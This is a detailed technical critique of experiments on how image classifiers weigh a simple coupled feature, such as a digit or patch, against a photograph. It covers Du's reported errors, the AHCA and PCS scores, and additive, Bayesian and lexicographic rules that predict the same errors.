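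The main example repeats digits, so a designer should also specify how they are reused. If some of the handwritten 1s appeared only with cats, a network could learn to recognise those particular 1s and label the images without using the photograph. Random pairing makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Reuse is more helpful in the test set, where CIFAR-10 has just enough photographs for each to appear once with a 1 and once with a 2. Any difference between the two answers would then come from the digit. The 8,000 test images would contain only 4,000 different photographs, however, so they should not count as 8,000 independent trials.

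Random seeds, which fix a network's starting weights and the order of its training images, can affect which features it uses, but Du's 2023 paper gives single accuracy figures with no range across seeds. The training algorithm also matters, and Du used only SGD. In *The Rich and the Simple*, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of digit and photograph averaged 0.81% with SGD and 14.17% with Adam. With the digit blacked out, the figures were 1.66% and 20.63%.

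Finally, each feature needs a baseline, a network trained on that feature alone. A coarse feature that the network cannot detect will have no effect, whatever the coupling. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) deliberately includes such a case, a set of pictures of animals and plants from Asia and Europe. Identifying the continent is so much harder than telling animals from plants that the set has "no practical spurious correlation". If a network ignored the continent, that would not show the order in which it uses features. In the main example, a network trained on digits alone should reach 50% on matched pairs, the most that the digit allows.

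The baseline for the fine feature shows how many errors would occur without coupling. Du's network trained only on photographs reached 87.75%, so the 100% in the fine-only column is unattainable in practice. The network would mistake some dogs for cats whichever digit came with them, so only errors beyond that number are evidence that the digit changed the answer.

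## What the trained networks did and what the scores measure

In the main example, the trained network almost always gave one of the two labels that had occurred with the digit. Du tested it on 4,000 images containing a 1, half of which showed a dog or a truck. The network labelled all but 11 of them (99.73%) "automobile" or "cat". Its accuracy over both digits was 49.24%, just below the 50% that the coarse-first rule would reach if it made no errors in recognising the photographs.

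The photograph still affected which of the two labels the network chose. The network answered "cat" for 990 of the 1,000 dogs with a 1. Du measured this tendency across the whole test set with *semantic accuracy*, which counts an answer as correct if it names the right kind of object, a vehicle or an animal. The network scored 96.83%. A network that got every matched pair right but chose at random between the digit's two labels for the rest would score 75%.

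The result for dogs is somewhat high. If nearly all the correct answers came from matched pairs, the network labelled about 98.5% of those pairs correctly, and its semantic accuracy on mismatched pairs must have been about 95%. The other three mismatched combinations would then average roughly 94%.

Networks also confuse these classes without any coupling. Du's baseline network, which saw only photographs, had an accuracy of 87.75% and a semantic accuracy of 98.30%, so it gave 10.55% of the images a wrong label of the right kind, and these made up about 86% of its errors. The coupling made such errors more than four times as common, raising their share of all answers to 47.59%. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) had already found, in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, that the confusions of ordinary image classifiers follow a hierarchy of similar classes.

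Swapping the roles of the photograph and the digit removed nearly all the errors. With the photograph as the coarse feature and the digit as the fine one, the network's answers followed the digit about 99% of the time, even when an automobile was paired with a 7 or a cat with a 1. Unfamiliar combinations alone therefore can't explain the errors in the main example, and the network doesn't simply follow whichever feature is coarse.

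Du concludes that the network prioritizes the digit "regardless of its predictive power" and uses the photograph only when the digit does not determine the label. The evidence that it uses the photograph comes only from the main example, because in the swapped design the digit alone determines the label.

### Patches, digits and photographs

Patches overrode digits in much the same way. Du reports that all test predictions in the patch-digit design followed the patch "without any exceptions". The networks therefore classified a 7 with the upper-left patch as a 1 or a 2, the only digits that had appeared with that patch in training.

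The choice within each pair was less clear-cut than in the main example, where the network gave dogs and trucks different labels. Here the network labeled a large share of both the 7s and the 9s "2" when they appeared with the upper-left patch. Du's explanation is that, of the two available labels, 2 looks more like a 7 or a 9 than 1 does. But in training the network only had to tell 1s from 2s when that patch was present, so it could have learned to detect a single upright stroke and label any digit without one "2", whether or not it looked much like a 2.

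When the roles were reversed, so that the digit was coarse and the patch's position determined the label, accuracy was 100%. The network did not need the digit to predict the label.

Only the three-feature design combines patches with photographs. Du reports that the network followed the patch first, then the digit, then the photograph, as the two-feature experiments would suggest. The most important prediction is for conflicts between patch and digit, such as an upper-left patch with a 5. According to the reported order, the network chooses among the labels that go with the patch, although the 5 alone would have narrowed the options further. Du presents this result as confusion matrices and gives no summary score.

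### Background colour and damaged photographs

On the inverted digits, Du's network consistently gave images with a white background a label from 0 to 4 and images with a black background a label from 5 to 9, whichever digit they showed. When the background didn't match the digit, the network labelled most 4s as "9" and most 3s as "5", and it also made the reverse errors.

Du notes that these digits are nearly linearly separable, so a very simple classifier can tell most of them apart. Yet when the background and the shape conflicted, the network classified by the background. However, inverting the colours changes the digit's pixels as well as the background's, and the training data included no light 3 on a dark background. Some of the errors could therefore have occurred because the network failed to recognise familiar shapes in reversed colours. The main example avoids this problem because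 adding a different digit in a separate channel leaves the photograph unchanged.

The experiment on damaged photographs gave the weakest result. The test set contained 50,000 images: the 10,000 original test photographs and four damaged copies of each. Most kinds of damage strongly influenced the prediction, often pushing it into the two classes that had shown that damage in training.

Du acknowledges that the hierarchical pattern is "not easily visualizable" here, since there are five groups, and argues that the answers within each group were at least not spread evenly. This is weak evidence for a second choice based on the photograph, because the answers would also be uneven if the network gave one of the two labels more often to foggy images, whatever they showed. Damage also removes detail from the photograph, so varying the coarse feature also weakens the fine one.

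### A second network, but no replication

Du repeated all these experiments on the multilayer perceptron with ten hidden layers and found the same pattern, though it was less pronounced for the damaged photographs. ResNet-18 applies the same small filters across the whole image, whereas a perceptron has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on such filters. Du used the same datasets and training settings for both networks, so the comparison doesn't test whether the pattern depends on those.

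No replication of these experiments appears to have been published. The choice of test images is unlikely to explain the large effects in the main example, because with 1,000 dog images the sampling error on a figure of 99% is only about 0.3 percentage points. Results could still vary by much more than that between training runs.

### Two scores for the same errors

Du's 2024 version of the paper adds two summary scores. The *Average Hierarchical Classification Accuracy* (AHCA) measures how strongly the answers for each combination of features concentrate on one of the labels that go with its coarse value. The *Prediction Consistency Score* (PCS) measures how consistently the answers follow the fine feature when the coarse feature changes.

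The printed formula should use the maximum, which returns a proportion that can be averaged, instead of "arg max", which returns a label such as "cat". The reported figures also make sense only if the calculation treats each combination of coarse and fine values separately. If it pooled all the images containing a 1, the coarse-first rule would label half of them "automobile" and half "cat", and its score would be no better than that of random guessing.

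Let $p(k \mid a, y)$ be the share of test images with coarse value $a$ and fine value $y$ that the network labels $k$. All four designs for which Du reports scores have eight combinations and two labels in each subset $S(a)$. The version of AHCA that fits the reported figures is then

$$\text{AHCA} = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{a,\,y} \left( 2 \max_{k \in S(a)} p(k \mid a, y) - 1 \right)$$

A combination contributes 1 if all its images receive the same label from the subset, 0 if they divide equally between the two labels, and −1 if none of them receives either label. The reported scores are:

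| Coarse feature | Fine feature | AHCA (%) | PCS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Photograph | 93.65 | 49.35 |
| Photograph | Digit | 0.93 | 99.24 |
| Patch | Digit | 78.05 | 49.96 |
| Digit | Patch | 0.00 | 100.00 |

PCS is close to ordinary accuracy on the decoupled test set. In the main example, PCS is 49.35% and accuracy is 49.24%. A value near 50% means the coarse feature overrode the fine one in about half the combinations, and a value near 100% means it hardly ever did.

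The network in the last row always followed the patch, so each of the four matched combinations contributed 1 to the AHCA, each of the four mismatched ones contributed −1, and the average was 0.00%. In the photograph-digit design, the score of 0.93% implies that the photograph had a slight effect. Even if the network got every matched pair right, about 0.9% of the mismatched images must have received the more common of their photograph's two labels.

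In the main example, AHCA repeats what semantic accuracy had already measured. Each digit goes with one vehicle and one animal, and the network nearly always chose one of these two labels. The share of images that received the more common label was therefore almost the same as the share that received a label of the right kind. Rescaling semantic accuracy so that an even split counts as 0 gives

$$2 \times 0.9683 - 1 = 0.9366$$

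which differs from the reported 93.65% by only 0.01 percentage points. The two numbers are not independent evidence for a hierarchical pattern.

### Different behaviour, same score

Neither score shows which rule produced the answers. The table below gives the ideal scores of six rules on the main example's test set, again assuming no errors in reading the photographs a rule uses. It lists accuracy in place of PCS.

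| Rule | AHCA | Accuracy | Semantic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-first | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Fine-only | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Random choice within the digit's subset | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| One fixed label for each digit | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| Correct on matched pairs, random within the subset otherwise | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Correct on matched pairs, one default label for each digit otherwise | 100% | 50% | 75% |

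A network can get an AHCA of 0% by ignoring the digit, which is the coarse feature, or by using the digit and then guessing. Accuracy distinguishes these cases here, so AHCA and accuracy should at least appear together.

A high AHCA is also ambiguous. Suppose a network labels matched pairs correctly but answers "cat" for every mismatched image that has a 1, whether the image shows a dog or a truck. All the answers for each combination fall on one label, so AHCA is 100% and accuracy is 50%, the same scores the coarse-first rule gets. AHCA is high when the answers concentrate on any one label in the subset, whether or not that label suits the photograph. Semantic accuracy reveals the failure, because it falls from 100% to 75%.

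The patch-digit result comes close to this case. Its PCS implies that the network got about 99.9% of matched pairs right, so an AHCA of 78.05% means that about 78% of the images in a typical mismatched combination received the more common label. That label was 2 for both 7s and 9s with an upper-left patch. AHCA measures how concentrated the labels are within each combination, so it doesn't show that these two combinations mostly received the same label.

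Matched pairs also inflate the score. A network that gets them all right has an AHCA of 50% even if it guesses within the subset on every mismatched pair, so 78.05% is less impressive than it looks. The ideal scores also change with the design. Rescaling the score in the same way, with chance at 0 and certainty at 1, would give the fine-only rule 37.5% on Du's inverted digits, which have five labels for each background, and −60% on the damaged photographs. An AHCA can therefore be interpreted only alongside the scores that simple rules would get on the same dataset.

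Default labels are common enough in other networks to be a practical concern. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compared people and image classifiers on photographs from 16 categories with 12 kinds of distortion, such as noise and rotation. It measured how often each category was mistaken for another, and whether the reverse mistake was equally common. People's errors were lopsided for more pairs of categories than the networks' errors were (71.2% against 53.5%), but only slightly lopsided. The average difference between the two directions was more than three times as large for the networks, whose wrong answers tended to fall into a few dominant categories.

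Several groups of networks had much more lopsided errors than people did but did not differ significantly from them in accuracy, so accuracy did not reveal this tendency. Caglar and colleagues also found that a single score for lopsidedness could not distinguish many weak tendencies from a few strong ones, and that the two had opposite effects on how performance declined in their simulations. AHCA has a similar weakness because it reduces the distribution of errors to one number.

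Near the start of training, a network's early layers can also overpredict certain classes, which *The Confusion is Real* (2026) calls "confusion hubs". Du tested networks after 150 passes through the data, so the hubs don't directly explain the patch-digit result, but they are another reason to check which labels a network wrongly predicts.

The full confusion matrix avoids these ambiguities, as long as there is a separate one for each coarse value. In the main example this takes 32 numbers, for two digits, four kinds of photograph and four possible answers. If the two digits were combined in one matrix, the coarse-first rule would show half of all dogs as "dog" and half as "cat", and a network that ignored the digit and could not tell dogs from cats would produce the same row. Du prints a separate matrix for each coarse value, and these matrices are better evidence than the scores that summarise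 them.

### Using the errors to measure similarity

Du suggests also using these errors to measure how similar two classes look to a network. To find out whether cats look more like dogs or trucks, one would train a network with one simple feature added to all the cat images and another added to all the dog and truck images. At test time, one would give the cat images the dog-and-truck feature instead and count how many the network labels "dog" and how many "truck". The paper leaves this test to future work and reports no results from it.

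The test is useful because it forces a choice. An accurate classifier makes so few mistakes that its confusion matrix provides little information about dissimilar classes. For example, a network with 97.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images makes only 239 errors, an average of fewer than three for each ordered pair of different classes. If the added feature overrode the photograph as strongly as the digit did, Du's test would provide about 1,000 informative answers from CIFAR-10's test photographs of cats.

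Ordinary errors can still reveal much of a class hierarchy. In *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers*, Kang and Lin (2021) used a network with that same accuracy and another at 93.64%. They averaged the two error rates for each pair of classes (cats classified as dogs and dogs as cats), merged the classes with the highest averages, and repeated the process on the merged groups. Both networks' trees agreed with WordNet, a database of relations between English words, on how to arrange eight of the ten classes. The two trees differed mainly on frogs, which the less accurate network's tree grouped with birds.

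An older measure has a clearer interpretation. In *ClassSim*, Arino and Kikuta (2018) also average the two error rates, and show that for an ideal classifier the result reflects how much the two classes overlap, meaning how often an image could equally well have come from either. On 16 classes of images from a web search, the class most similar to "city" was "buildings" by their measure and "ocean" by an earlier method based on features such as colour.

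Du's test measures which side of the network's boundary between dogs and trucks the cats fall on. The cats always have their own simple feature in training, so the network learns to tell dogs from trucks but never needs to learn what a cat looks like. If it separates dogs from trucks partly by the background, its answers for cats will depend on where people photograph them. Its answers could also change if the alternatives were dogs and ships.

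A favoured label would also distort the result. In *On the Normalization of Confusion Matrices*, Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) point out that the entries of a confusion matrix reflect both how similar the classes are and how much the network overpredicts some labels. They mainly address datasets where some classes are more common than others. Du's dataset is balanced, but a favoured label has the same effect on the matrix. To correct for it, they divide each row by its total, then each column by its total, and repeat until every row and column adds up to 1.

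An invented example based on the patch-digit design shows what this does. Suppose that, with an upper-left patch, the network labels 7s and 9s as follows:

| True digit | Called 1 | Called 2 | Called 1, adjusted | Called 2, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30% | 70% | 66% | 34% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% | 34% | 66% |

Judging by the raw figures, both digits seem to look like a 2. After the adjustment, a 7 seems to look more like a 1 than a 9 does, which the network's general tendency to answer "2" had obscured. If the network had called 90% of both digits "2", all four adjusted figures would be 50%, and we could learn nothing from the errors about the difference between 7s and 9s. However, the adjustment also removes any real tendency for both digits to look more like a 2. It also needs at least two classes to compare, so it can't be applied to the proposed test on cats, which produces only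 one row.

Similarity may also depend on direction. To a particular network, cats may look more like dogs than dogs look like cats. Kang and Lin average the two directions because they want one number for each pair. Measuring the reverse direction with Du's test would require a new training set and a new network. Testing every class in CIFAR-10 against every pair of the other nine would take 360 networks. Giving all nine the same simple feature would reduce this to ten, but nearly all the predictions might then go to the most similar class, leaving the rest unranked.

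Du compares the proposal with *local elasticity*, a measure from He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*. They adjust a network's weights using one example, $x$, and record how much its output changes for another, $x'$. If $\Delta(x)$ is the size of the change in the output for $x$, and $\Delta(x')$ the size of the change for $x'$, the similarity is

$$S(x, x') = \frac{\Delta(x')}{\Delta(x)}$$

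A high value means that learning about one image changes the network's answer for the other almost as much as its answer for the first. This measure compares individual images and needs no added feature. But it may not be symmetric either, and it depends on the network's weights when the adjustment is made.

He and Su tested whether these similarities could separate two classes without labels for them. They trained networks to tell a mixed group, such as cars and birds, from a third class, and then used the similarities to split the mixed group in two. Guessing would be right about half the time. On six pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the most accurate version of their method for each pair scored between 53.5% and 63.0%. It did better on some pairs of handwritten digits, reaching 97.6% for 5s and 9s with a convolutional network.

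## Decision rules that are not hierarchical but predict the same errors

Du's networks made almost exactly the errors that the coarse-first rule predicts. Other rules predict the same errors, including some in which neither feature comes first. A network could multiply the evidence from the digit and the photograph, add a score for each, or combine two simple distinctions. Any of these could lead it to label a dog paired with a 1 as "cat".

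### Multiplying the evidence

Du does not give the following derivation, but it needs only Bayes' rule and the recipe for the training set. Each photograph received a random image of the digit that goes with its label. Among images with the same label, the photograph therefore reveals nothing about the digit image, and the digit image reveals nothing about the photograph. If $y$ is the label, $d$ the digit and $x$ the photograph, the probability of each label is

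$$p(y \mid d, x) \propto p(y)\, p(d \mid y)\, p(x \mid y)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". Each label's probability is the product of its three numbers divided by the sum of the products for all four labels.

The factor $p(d \mid y)$ narrows the choice to two labels. In training, every automobile and cat came with a 1, and no dog or truck did. For an image with a 1, this factor is therefore 1 for "automobile" and "cat" and 0 for "dog" and "truck", and multiplying by zero rules out the last two whatever the photograph shows. All four labels are equally common, so the predicted label is whichever of "automobile" and "cat" fits the photograph better.

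The coarse-first rule gives this same answer, but a product does not depend on the order of its factors. A system could get the same result by using the photograph first and the digit last, or both at once.

Doctors can combine test results in the same way. *Integrating and Testing Natural Frequencies, Naïve Bayes, and Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (Woike, Hoffrage and Martignon, 2017) gives an example with 10,000 women, 100 of whom have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and about 10% of those without it, and an ultrasound is positive for 95% and 4% of the same groups. If the tests are independent within each group, a woman who tests positive on both has a two-in-three chance of having cancer, whichever test the doctor considers first. This method is called naive Bayes because it assumes independence without checking, but in Du's training set random pairing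 makes the assumption true.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves a version of the result for two labels. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two labels' probabilities. If two features are independent given the label, the log-odds given both features are the sum of the log-odds given each one, minus the log-odds of the labels' overall frequencies, which would otherwise be counted twice.

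### When both features are certain

The product rule fails for a dog with a 1 if both features are completely certain:

| Label | Fits the digit | Fits the photograph | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every product is zero, so dividing by their total means dividing zero by zero. This image has zero probability under the training data, so Bayes' rule cannot supply a label for it. Woike and colleagues raise the same problem for a doctor who relies on records of earlier patients and sees a patient with a new combination of results.

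A network's probabilities are never exactly zero, so it always gives an answer. That answer depends on which feature leaves less doubt. Suppose the photograph favours "dog" over "cat" by 1,000 to 1, and the digit favours "cat" over "dog" by a million to 1. Multiplying these odds makes "cat" the better answer by 1,000 to 1. If the digit favoured "cat" by only 100 to 1, "dog" would win by 10 to 1.

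The same comparison can explain the swapped design, in which the digit determines the label. When an automobile appears with a 7, the photograph favours the labels 1 and 2, while the digit favours 7. If the digit again leaves less doubt, the network outputs 7. Du describes the two designs with separate formulas, one that narrows the labels and one that uses only the simple feature, whereas the product rule covers both without assuming an order.

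### Adding scores

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The resulting *additive rule* gives each label a score from each feature, adds the scores and chooses the label with the highest total. Suppose a photograph of a dog gives the scores in the second column below, and the digit 1 adds a fixed gain to "cat" and "automobile". The numbers are invented.

| Label | Photograph | Total with a gain of 10 | Total with a gain of 5 | Total with a gain of 1 |
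|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat | 4 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Truck | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Automobile | −3 | 7 | 2 | −2 |
| **Prediction** | | **Cat** | **Cat** | **Dog** |

The network outputs "cat" whenever the gain is more than 2, the amount by which the photograph favours "dog" over "cat". A gain of 10 means that the digit favours its own labels by about 22,000 to 1, and a gain of 1 means less than 3 to 1. A confusion matrix could not distinguish a gain of 5 from a gain of 10, because the network would output "cat" with either.

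The second-ranked label could distinguish such a rule from a hierarchical one. With a gain of 10, both of the digit's labels rank above the other two, as they would if the network used the digit first and the photograph only to break ties, but with a gain of 5, "dog" ranks second.

### An equivalence from decision research

In research on human choice, a lexicographic rule compares options on the most important attribute and uses the next attribute only to break ties. A weighted sum of yes-or-no attributes ranks options in the same order if each attribute's weight is larger than the weights of all less important attributes combined. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved this in 2002, as Kohli and Jedidi (2007) recount in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*.

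Weights of 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition. An option with only the first attribute scores 4, and an option with only the other two scores 3. Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, note that a lexicographic comparison of this kind is the same as comparing two binary numbers. The binary number 100 is larger than 011 because no combination of later digits can outweigh the first.

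Kohli and Jedidi extend the condition to attributes with more than two levels. The smallest step on the most important attribute must be worth more than the largest possible combined change from all the others. In the example above, the photograph's scores range from −3 to 6, a span of 9. A gain of 10 exceeds this, so the sum ranks all four labels as a digit-first rule would. For a photograph with a wider span, a gain of 10 might not be enough, whereas a strict digit-first rule would still rank the labels by digit first.

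Woike and colleagues describe a medical decision tree that helps show the difference in process. It is for patients who may be having a heart attack. If a particular part of the electrocardiogram is elevated, the patient is at high risk. If not, the doctor asks whether chest pain is the main symptom. If it isn't, the patient is at low risk. If it is, the doctor looks for any of several other symptoms, and finding one means the patient is at high risk.

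Scoring the three findings 4, 2 and 1 points and classifying any total above 2 as high risk gives the same decision as the tree for all eight combinations. But the tree needs only the first question for 33 of the 89 patients in the original data, while the sum always needs all three answers. Woike and colleagues therefore describe the two methods as equivalent "not as processes but in their output". An observer could tell them apart by watching which questions a doctor asks. Du's networks receive the digit and the photograph together, so an observer would have to look for the corresponding evidence in their internal activity.

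Priority can also belong to one value of a feature rather than the whole feature. Kohli and Jedidi asked people to rate 16 imaginary notebook computers. One person ranked every Dell first and compared the rest on price, using brand again only to break ties. Similarly, fog might override a photograph in a network's decision even if blur does not. The additive rule would represent this with a separate gain for each kind of damage, which would fit Du's finding that most, but not all, kinds strongly influenced the predictions.

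### Networks that add

For some learning systems, adding is the only option when a pair is unfamiliar. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied kernel models, a simplified stand-in for neural networks in which the internal features stay fixed and only the final weights change. They assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. For an input with components $z_1$ and $z_2$, they proved that the output has this form:

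$$\text{pair seen in training: } f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2) \qquad \text{new pair: } f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2)$$

The term $f_{12}$ lets the model memorise the correct answer for any pair in the training set. A new pair has no such term, so the model can only sum one value per component. If this held for each label's score in Du's task, the score for a dog with a 1 would be a value for the dog plus a value for the 1, as in the additive rule.

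Real image classifiers are not kernel models, but Lippl and Stachenfeld found that several behave similarly. They trained convolutional networks on joined MNIST digits, and residual networks (the family that includes ResNet-18) and vision transformers on joined CIFAR-10 photographs. An additive model predicted the networks' responses well, but an additive model can also solve these tasks, and the theory sets no numerical limits on what deep networks do. The result makes an additive explanation of Du's errors plausible but does not establish it.

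A sum of two terms can solve one of these tasks, even though the task looks hierarchical. A context signal determines which of two other features decides the answer, so it is natural to describe the solution as checking the context first and then the relevant feature. In the sum, one term combines the context with the first feature, the other combines the context with the second, and each term is zero when its feature is irrelevant. The deep networks did better than chance on this task when training left out relatively few combinations, and worse than chance when it left out the most.

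Some researchers build the additive form deliberately. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) train one network to pick up the spurious feature and then freeze it. While training a second network, they add its scores to the first network's log-probabilities, which pushes the second network towards the features that the first one missed. The system learns the spurious feature first but combines the two networks' outputs in a sum, where neither feature comes first. A system therefore need not use two features in the order it learned them.

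### Hard trees and smooth scores

Very different scores can produce the same decisions. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) proves this for trees that separate the inputs inside a box from those outside it. Such a tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the box. Kumar measures a function's complexity by its Radon total variation, which corresponds to the size of the weights a very wide network with one hidden layer needs to represent the function.

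A hard tree has infinite Radon total variation, so a network with one hidden layer and a limit on this quantity cannot match the tree's output to arbitrary accuracy. Smoothing the splits by replacing each jump with an S-shaped curve doesn't help if the tree has splits in two or more directions, because the value is still infinite.

Matching the tree's decisions is much easier. Kumar constructs a smooth score that equals 1 everywhere in the box and falls below 1 outside it. Its Radon total variation is finite, and a cutoff of 1 recovers the box exactly. A network can therefore make all of a tree's decisions using scores that lack the tree's abrupt jumps.

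Kumar's results apply to networks with a single hidden layer and to boxes whose sides line up with the input's coordinates. Du's networks have many layers, and a digit is a pattern of pixels rather than a single coordinate. The results therefore don't rule out a tree inside these networks, but they show that tree-like decisions are weak evidence for one.

### Two distinctions that solve the whole training set

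The rules so far assume that the network can tell a dog from a cat and that the digit overrules it. Du's main example doesn't require that ability. Two yes-or-no distinctions, between 1 and 2 and between vehicle and animal, are enough to label every training image:

| | Vehicle | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| **Digit 1** | Automobile | Cat |
| **Digit 2** | Truck | Dog |

A network that had learned only these distinctions would process a dog with a 1 as "1, animal" and output "cat". For the same reason, it would classify a truck with a 1 as an automobile. A person who can tell cats from dogs would see these images as mismatched pairs, but this network could not detect the mismatch, so the digit would not be overriding any conflicting evidence from the object.

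A rule can give the same answer as a hierarchical one while counting the two distinctions equally. Suppose each label gets one point if it fits the digit and one if it fits the kind of object. For a dog with a 1, "cat" gets two points, "automobile" and "dog" get one each, and "truck" gets none, so the rule picks "cat".

This account fits Du's finding that the network named the right kind of object 96.83% of the time. It would also explain why a network trained on matched pairs might never learn to separate cats from dogs, since the digit already distinguishes them.

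A network can also simplify the task with the half-inverted digits. The background divides the ten labels into two groups of five, so the network needs only five categories of shape, each containing one digit from each group. If 4 and 9 shared a category, and 3 and 5 shared another, the network would confuse the digits within each pair whenever the background changed. Du reports these confusions, but the coarse-first rule also predicts them because the digits in each pair look similar.

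The account is less natural for the design with three features. There, the network has to use the photograph to separate a different pair of classes for each of the four digits, and no familiar distinction covers all four pairs. A network could still learn an arbitrary grouping, with airplanes, birds, deer and frogs on one side, but it would be less likely to ignore the differences within each group.

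### What the digit is worth

Using the digit makes the network more accurate on images like those it trained on. Du reports an overall accuracy of 49.24%, and matched pairs are half the test set, so the network's accuracy on them is at most 98.5%. It can classify a mismatched pair correctly only if it predicts a label outside the digit's subset, which it did for 11 of the 4,000 images with a 1. If it did so about equally often for images with a 2, at most about 22 of its correct answers came from mismatched pairs, and its accuracy on matched pairs was at least 97.9%.

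The network trained on photographs alone reached 87.75% accuracy, so adding the digit reduced errors from roughly 12 in 100 to 2 in 100.

In most of its errors, the baseline confused two labels of the same kind, such as "cat" and "dog", and in Du's split the digit resolves exactly these confusions. Removing all of these errors would raise accuracy to 98.30%, which is within the range that the coupled network's results imply. A better photograph classifier would gain less because it would make fewer of these errors.

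Relying on the digit is sensible given the training data and becomes a mistake only when the pairing changes. In the decoupled test set, $p(d \mid y)$ is the same for all four labels, so the best rule ignores the digit, but the network still applies the value from training.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* uses artificial data to show that an unstable feature can either hurt or help accuracy. One feature agreed with the label 75% of the time in both the training and test sets. Another agreed 95% and 70% of the time in two training sets but only 10% of the time in the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way had 9.9% accuracy on the test set. A method that used unlabelled test data to relearn how the second feature related to the label reached 89.2%, above the 75% available from the stable feature alone.

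### Tests on the trained network

Changing the digit gradually could help to separate the rules. In Du's images the digit has its own channel, so one can blend a 1 into a 2 without altering the photograph. Suppose the digit adds 10 points in total to the "dog" and "cat" scores, divided in proportion to the blend. For the dog in the earlier example, with scores of 6 for "dog" and 4 for "cat", the answer would change from "cat" to "dog" when the digit was 40% a 2. For a cat with those scores reversed, it would change at 60%.

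If the network read the digit first and then chose within a subset, both photographs would change label at the same blend, where its reading of the digit switched from 1 to 2. A network that had learned only the two distinctions would do the same, because the photograph would not help it choose between "cat" and "dog". If the scores from the digit switched very abruptly, though, the two label changes could be so close together that only small steps in the blend would show them as separate.

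Another test, which needs no new images, is to add up the probabilities that the network gives to the digit's two labels and check whether the total depends on the photograph.

| Test | Digit first, then photograph | Added scores | Two distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend a 1 into a 2 | Dogs and cats change label together | Dogs become "dog" before cats do | Dogs and cats change label together |
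| Total probability of the digit's two labels | Same for every photograph | Lower for a dog with a 1 than for a cat with a 1 | Same for every photograph |
| Remove the digit | Depends on how the first step treats a blank | A dog is labelled "dog" | "Cat" and "dog" are equally likely for a dog |

The differences in total probability may be tiny. With a gain of 10, the two labels outside the digit's subset have a combined probability of about 1 in 3,000 for the dog in the example and about 1 in 160,000 for the opposite cat. The subset's total rounds to 100% in both cases, but the odds differ by a factor of about 55, so log-odds are a better comparison than percentages.

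A clear dependence on the photograph would count against a strict two-step rule. A constant total would fit both that rule and the two distinctions equally well. Neither result would show the order of events inside the network.

### Tests that need new training data

A perfect coupling pushes the rules towards the same answers. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training images for each label had the wrong digit, Bayes' rule would give the digit a limited gain:

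$$\text{gain} = \ln \frac{1 - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

This is 2.2 when 10% of images break the coupling, 3.7 at 2.5% and 4.6 at 1%. With no exceptions it has no limit. A network that weighed the evidence in this way would make fewer errors as the coupling weakened, starting with the clearest dogs, whereas a strict digit-first rule would still override every photograph. At 10%, the weighing network would still narrowly label the dog in the example a "cat", but it would correctly label a dog whose photograph favoured "dog" by 3 points instead of 2.

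Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on weaker couplings of this kind. In their ten-label set of joined digits and photographs, 10% of the training images broke the pairing, and in a set of joined digits, 2.5% did. Networks trained with larger learning rates relied less on the spurious feature, so the data alone don't determine the gain. These sets can't show how a network narrows several options, because each value of the spurious feature went with one label.

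Regrouping the labels would be a stricter test of the digit's influence. If 1 went with automobiles and trucks, and 2 with cats and dogs, the network would have to use the photograph to tell cats from dogs, and telling vehicles from animals would no longer be enough. With the scores in the earlier example, the digit would need a gain of more than 8 to turn a dog with a 1 into a truck, compared with 2 to turn it into a cat in Du's grouping. The additive rule therefore predicts that a moderate gain would produce errors in Du's grouping but not in this one, while the coarse-first rule predicts errors in both.

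The regrouped digit would also be less useful because it would resolve only confusions between vehicles and animals, which made up 1.70 percentage points of the baseline's errors. A network trained on such a set, or on a weaker coupling, might learn different scores from the photograph as well as a different gain. The result would show which rule that network followed, but it might not apply to Du's original network.

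### Why results near 100% cannot decide

Du reports that 99.73% of images with a 1 received one of the digit's two labels. All these rules predict that result if the digit is clear enough. Only the 11 exceptions could distinguish the rules, and the percentage does not show which images they were. The exceptions should be about equally common among matched and mismatched pairs if the network misread a few digits, but should nearly all be unusually clear dogs and trucks if it weighed the digit against the photograph. If both kinds of pair were equally likely to produce an exception, the chance of all 11 being dogs or trucks would be 1 in 2,048.

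## Why one feature overrides another: simplicity, reliability or signal strength

An additive rule can classify a dog with a 1 as a "cat", but it does not explain why the digit's gain is so large. Du's explanation is that networks use features in ascending order of complexity and that digits are less complex than photographs.

The paper does not measure complexity separately. Du observes that the network prioritized the digit whether or not the digit determined the label, and infers from this that MNIST has a "strictly simpler complexity" than CIFAR-10. Using complexity to explain the priority would then be circular. Patches, digits and photographs also differ in other ways that could produce the same order of priority.

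### What else separates a digit from a photograph

| | Patch | Digit | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when it determined the label | 100% | 99.24% | 87.75% |
| Variation within a class | None | Handwriting | Pose, lighting, background, breed or model |
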